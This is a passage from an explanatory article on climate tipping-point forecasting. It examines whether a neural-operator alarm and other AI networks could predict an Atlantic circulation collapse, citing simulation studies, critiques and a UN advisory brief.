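Here V is the volume of the box, S is its salinity, Sₜ is the salinity of the tropical Atlantic, q is the strength of the AMOC, K is the exchange of water by winds, F is the inflow of fresh water and S₀ is a reference salinity of 35. Like the mass equation in the cloud test, this equation covers only part of the physics and includes the forcing, F.

The real ocean conserves salt just as strictly, but checking a forecast would require measuring salinity and currents down to the deep ocean, as well as the fresh water from rain, rivers and melting ice. Researchers fill gaps in these data with estimates. In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) include these estimates among their reasons for doubting predicted tipping dates, along with changes over time in how much of the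 ocean the measurements cover.

Both problems would affect the RNO alarm. A field with estimated values may not conserve salt, so even a perfect forecast of it could have a physics loss above zero. Calibration could offset much of a constant error, but coverage changes as researchers add or lose instruments. If the error slowly rose as a result, it could look like an approaching tipping point.

### What if emissions stop rising?

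Future carbon dioxide levels depend on political choices, so climate scientists usually make a separate projection for each of several emissions paths. The RNO as built can't do this, because it doesn't take the carbon dioxide level as an input and all its cloud runs followed the same rising curve. If countries halted the rise, the RNO would probably go on forecasting as though it continued.

Suppose a network that forecasts x in the cubic equation used earlier, dx/dt = p + x − x³, has learned that p always rises. Its forecast for a date when p should have reached 0.3 satisfies the equation with that value, but p levels off at 0.2. Checking the forecast against the true value of p gives a physics loss of exactly 0.1, ten times the threshold of 0.01 in the earlier example. The alarm would go off because the system had stopped moving towards its tipping point.

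A network that received the planned forcing as an input, as some reservoir computers do, could avoid this mistake. It would need training runs with different forcing paths, including some that level off or fall.

### How much notice is enough?

Whether the method could forecast a tipping point in the real climate depends on what people would do with the warning. To prevent a collapse, they would need it before the circulation passed its threshold, but the method predicts when the change will become visible, which can be long after the threshold is passed.

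Lohmann illustrates this delay with 10,000 noisy runs of a simple tipping equation. The forcing rises steadily for 15 time units and crosses the threshold halfway through. Variance and autocorrelation climb steeply only long after the crossing, shortly before the visible change. When Lohmann estimates them from a single run, which is all a real forecaster has, they increase much less.

An RNO alarm with a horizon of a few years could therefore correctly predict when the AMOC would collapse, yet still come after the threshold had been crossed. Even then it might be of some use, because a system that tips slowly can sometimes return to its old state if the forcing reverses in time. A late warning would also help people adapt, though a few years is little time to change a continent's farming or infrastructure.

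### AI forecasts of a simulated Atlantic

No one has yet published a test of the RNO on the AMOC, but other groups have trained networks to predict its collapse in simulations. Zhang and colleagues tuned their box model to HadGEM3, a detailed climate model. They increased the inflow of fresh water steadily over 50 to 1,500 years, then held it constant for another 2,000. They ran each scenario 20,000 times with different random noise.

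Oceanographers measure such flows in sverdrups (Sv), or millions of cubic metres per second. Without noise, the circulation collapsed at 0.53 Sv when the inflow rose very slowly, but at 0.41 Sv when it rose within 200 years. Noise lowered the average threshold for the slow rise to 0.43 Sv. With a rise to 0.39 Sv over 200 years, the circulation collapsed in only some runs.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safe limit is a zone of probability instead of a fixed threshold. This is a problem for any method that gives a single date, including the RNO alarm. If the same forcing can either cause a collapse or not, a forecaster needs to know how likely a collapse is as well as when it might happen.

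Their own network estimates that probability from 200 years of AMOC strength. They trained and tested it on 100,000 runs of a scenario in which the inflow reached 0.42 Sv over 800 years, and half of the runs collapsed. At 150 and 200 years before the collapse, the network had some predictive skill, while variance and autocorrelation had none. About 100 years before, its probabilities for the collapsing runs rose above the range that contained 99% of those for the other runs. The network also worked in many other scenarios without retraining, but less well in some where the forcing rose quickly.

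The real AMOC record covers only about a ninth of the 200 years that this network needs. Zhang and colleagues removed the long-term trend from each run by subtracting the average of the runs that did not collapse. A forecaster can observe only one real ocean, so they would have to take that average from a climate model.

Hillier, Sleeman and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Surrogates for Emulating Stochastic Climate Tipping Dynamics*, trained a surrogate, a fast neural-network substitute for a simulator, on a six-box ocean model. From 50 years of data, it forecasts the whole course of the circulation over the remaining 950 years of a run in a single rollout. It identified 97.7% of the 389 Atlantic collapses in the test set, and its predicted dates had a correlation of 0.934 with the true ones. The surrogate ran 465 times as fast as the simulator.

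Hillier and colleagues gave the surrogate the future random disturbances in the freshwater flow, which no real forecaster would have. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.860. This drop gives some idea of how much not knowing the future forcing worsens a forecast, but the experiment withheld nothing else that would be unknown for a real ocean, such as the values of the model's constants.

Hillier and colleagues also trained the six-box surrogate only on runs that collapsed in the Atlantic or the Pacific, though only about 1.5% of the simulations did. In a random sample of 1,000 runs, a network with the same detection rate would catch nearly all of the 15 collapses. If it also gave a false alarm in 2% of the other 985 runs, to take an illustrative figure, it would raise about 20 false alarms, and more than half of its warnings would be wrong. A high detection rate is therefore weak evidence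 that a given warning of a rare event is correct.

In *Early Warning of Ocean Tipping Points*, Prime and Sinha (2026) used a far more detailed simulated ocean. They applied an existing general-purpose network to many HadGEM3 runs covering 1950 to 2100, with high future emissions. They first located tipping points with a statistical test for sudden changes, then gave the network only the data from before each one.

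The most useful variables were sea-surface height, which satellites already measure, and the depth of the mixed layer, the well-stirred water at the top of the ocean. But performance varied greatly by region. It was much better in the Labrador Sea than in the Irminger Sea, although the two lie on either side of southern Greenland. Prime and Sinha conclude that current networks are "not yet capable of robust tipping point detection" and recommend building new ones specifically for ocean data.

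The RNO works differently, so these results don't show that it would fail on the AMOC. Testing it on a box model would take little computing power, and researchers could compare it directly with networks trained on thousands of collapses.

### Can anyone predict the date?

In 2023 Peter Ditlevsen and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated from sea-surface temperatures that the AMOC would collapse around the middle of this century if emissions continued on their current course. Ben-Yami and colleagues argue that historical data cannot support such a date, even if the AMOC is approaching a tipping point. They object both to the quality of the data and to the assumptions needed to extend a past trend into the future.

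A small calculation shows how much those assumptions matter. Suppose the forcing rises steadily for a century and the AMOC's recovery rate falls by half. Near a saddle-node bifurcation, the square of the rate falls linearly. It would have dropped to a quarter of its original value, so at the same pace it would reach zero in about another 33 years.

But Lohmann points out that in several simple models the AMOC can lose stability through a Hopf bifurcation, where disturbances start to grow as oscillations instead of dying away. In that case the rate itself falls linearly, and the same data put the threshold 100 years away. The two measurements are not enough to determine which rule is right.

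Some researchers, including Du Plessis and colleagues, have responded by improving the extrapolation. Others, Zhang and colleagues, estimate a probability instead of a single date. Zhang's co-authors include Ben-Yami, Sebastian Bathiany and Niklas Boers, three of the four researchers who had argued against predicting tipping dates. Their probabilities show the uncertainty but don't remove it, because they still depend on the box model.

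Lohmann thinks that early warning signals can still serve as one line of evidence if they agree with physical theory and realistic models. But choosing the right signal takes detailed knowledge of the system, and these signals were attractive because they seemed to work without it. Boers has argued that the uncertainty calls for more caution, because every bit of warming makes tipping more likely, and Ben-Yami and colleagues don't treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

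The RNO alarm doesn't extrapolate a recovery rate, so it avoids the choice between 33 and 100 years. It assumes instead that the network's forecasts will start to break the physical law at the tipping point and not before. It also can't show how large the change will be. Lohmann describes a simple model in which the sinking stops in one part of the northern Atlantic and continues in another. An alarm for that partial collapse might look the same as one for a complete shutdown.

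### Weather and climate models beyond their training

AI weather models have had mixed results in forecasting conditions absent from their training data. For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones* (2025), Sun and colleagues retrained the weather model FourCastNet after removing every hurricane and typhoon of Category 3 or above from its training data. The retrained model could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, however, the model could still forecast them there with some skill because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

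In October 2026, the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth ran the headline *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, which needs a qualification. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The storm dropped 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a 100-kilometre square, while the most in the models' training data for that area was 33 mm. Five days ahead, the AI model GraphCast forecast 55 mm, but another model, FuXi, forecast less than 33 mm.

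Sun and colleagues found many similar storms with at least as much rain in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere, and they think GraphCast learned from those. They found no evidence that it had extrapolated from weaker storms around Dubai. They did not retrain GraphCast without the other storms, which would have tested their explanation directly. Pedram Hassanzadeh, one of the researchers, says more generally that the models "don't predict things they haven't seen" in the University of Chicago's *Could AI models forecast extreme weather events*.

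The Pacific has no equivalent of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) that carries warm water to the far north, so a network can't learn about the AMOC's collapse from another ocean. Low clouds may be different, because they already break up far from the coast. A network trained on many regions might learn enough from those break-ups to forecast one under higher carbon dioxide.

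The evidence is less encouraging for networks that simulate climate. *AI and climate modeling update*, by the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2026), reviews emulators, which are networks that imitate a physics-based model with much less computation. They work well on the tasks they were designed for, but a comparison project found that their responses were "very diverse and mostly unreliable" in tests such as uniformly warming the ocean. Schmidt attributes this to emulators learning correlations rather than physics. Existing emulators also have no built-in response to carbon dioxide.

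This seems to help the RNO alarm, which relies on a network going wrong after the system tips. But Schmidt also reports many cases in which a network that had passed its ordinary tests stopped conserving energy when researchers applied a forcing. An alarm that checked energy conservation could then go off even if the climate was nowhere near a tipping point. This makes a real-world alarm more likely to respond to unfamiliar conditions in general.

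A warming climate constantly produces unfamiliar conditions. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) notes that some new records already exceed the old ones by large margins, and that AI models tend to underestimate the most intense storms. Each such event could temporarily raise the physics loss. The team's method dates the tipping point from the first loss above the threshold, so a single spike could determine the forecast.

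Schmidt says one possible remedy is to train the RNO on simulations with complex, almost random changes in ocean temperature. Such changes are physically unrealistic, but results presented at a recent workshop suggest that emulators may learn cause and effect better from them. If the RNO could correctly forecast a wide range of harmless conditions, a failed forecast would be better evidence of tipping.

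### The objection that it is all models

On 22 October 2026, a week after Caltech's announcement, Willis Eschenbach criticised the study on the climate-sceptic blog Watts Up With That? in *Models Model Modeled Tipping Points* (Eschenbach, 2026). He imagines writing one program that simulates a horse race and another that predicts which simulated horse will win. However well the second program does, that is no evidence that it can pick winners at a real racetrack.

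The team used simulated data in every test, and in the cloud test the alarm checked forecasts against an equation from the simulator itself. The 11-day error therefore doesn't show how well scientists can forecast the Earth's climate.

The comparison is a weaker argument against simulated tests in general. A method that can't warn of an unseen event with clean data and exact equations has little chance with the real ocean. Simulations also provide the true date of the event and let researchers repeat the same history thousands of times to count missed events and false alarms, whereas the real climate would allow only one attempt.

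A simulation can't show whether it includes the processes that matter in the real system. Lohmann lists several influences on the AMOC that models may represent poorly, including the stabilising effects of Antarctic meltwater and Indian Ocean warming. A perfect score on a model that omits these influences wouldn't show how the alarm would perform in an ocean affected by them.

Researchers could narrow the gap in stages by training and calibrating the network on one climate model and testing it on another with different equations, so that it has not already learned the dynamics of the system it must forecast. Such tests need many long runs, but these may become easier to run. Schmidt cites a preprint by Koldunov and colleagues in which AI agents translated a full ocean model into code that runs on graphics processors.

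A wind tunnel could provide the first test on measured data. Engineers can map the air's velocity around a wing by tracking small particles in laser light, and they can make the wing stall as often as they like. For the ocean, Lohmann suggests looking for smaller transitions that have already happened, such as a change from deep to intermediate sinking in the Greenland Sea. Predicting the timing of one of these from earlier measurements alone would be direct evidence that the alarm can work outside a simulation.

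### Decisions without a date

In June 2026, four months before the PNAS paper appeared, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published a brief on Earth system tipping points. According to the United Nations University's summary, scientists are more certain for some systems than others about whether a threshold is near and how soon large changes could follow. The probability of reaching tipping points rises significantly with warming. The board considers several systems to be at increasing risk or already starting to tip, including the polar ice sheets, warm-water corals, the Amazon rainforest and the ocean's deep circulation.

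The summary mentions "improved methods" but doesn't single out the RNO or any other forecasting technique. Its advice is to get better at anticipating risks and to "make decisions even when there is a high level of uncertainty". The case for cutting emissions therefore doesn't depend on reliably predicting the date of a tipping point.

A probability of collapse for each of several emissions paths would be more useful for such decisions than one date. To produce these probabilities, the Caltech-led team would have to train the network on many forcing paths, supply the chosen path as an input and run many forecasts with different random disturbances. They would also need to show that the probabilities were accurate, for instance that about 30% of simulated runs given a 30% probability of tipping did tip.
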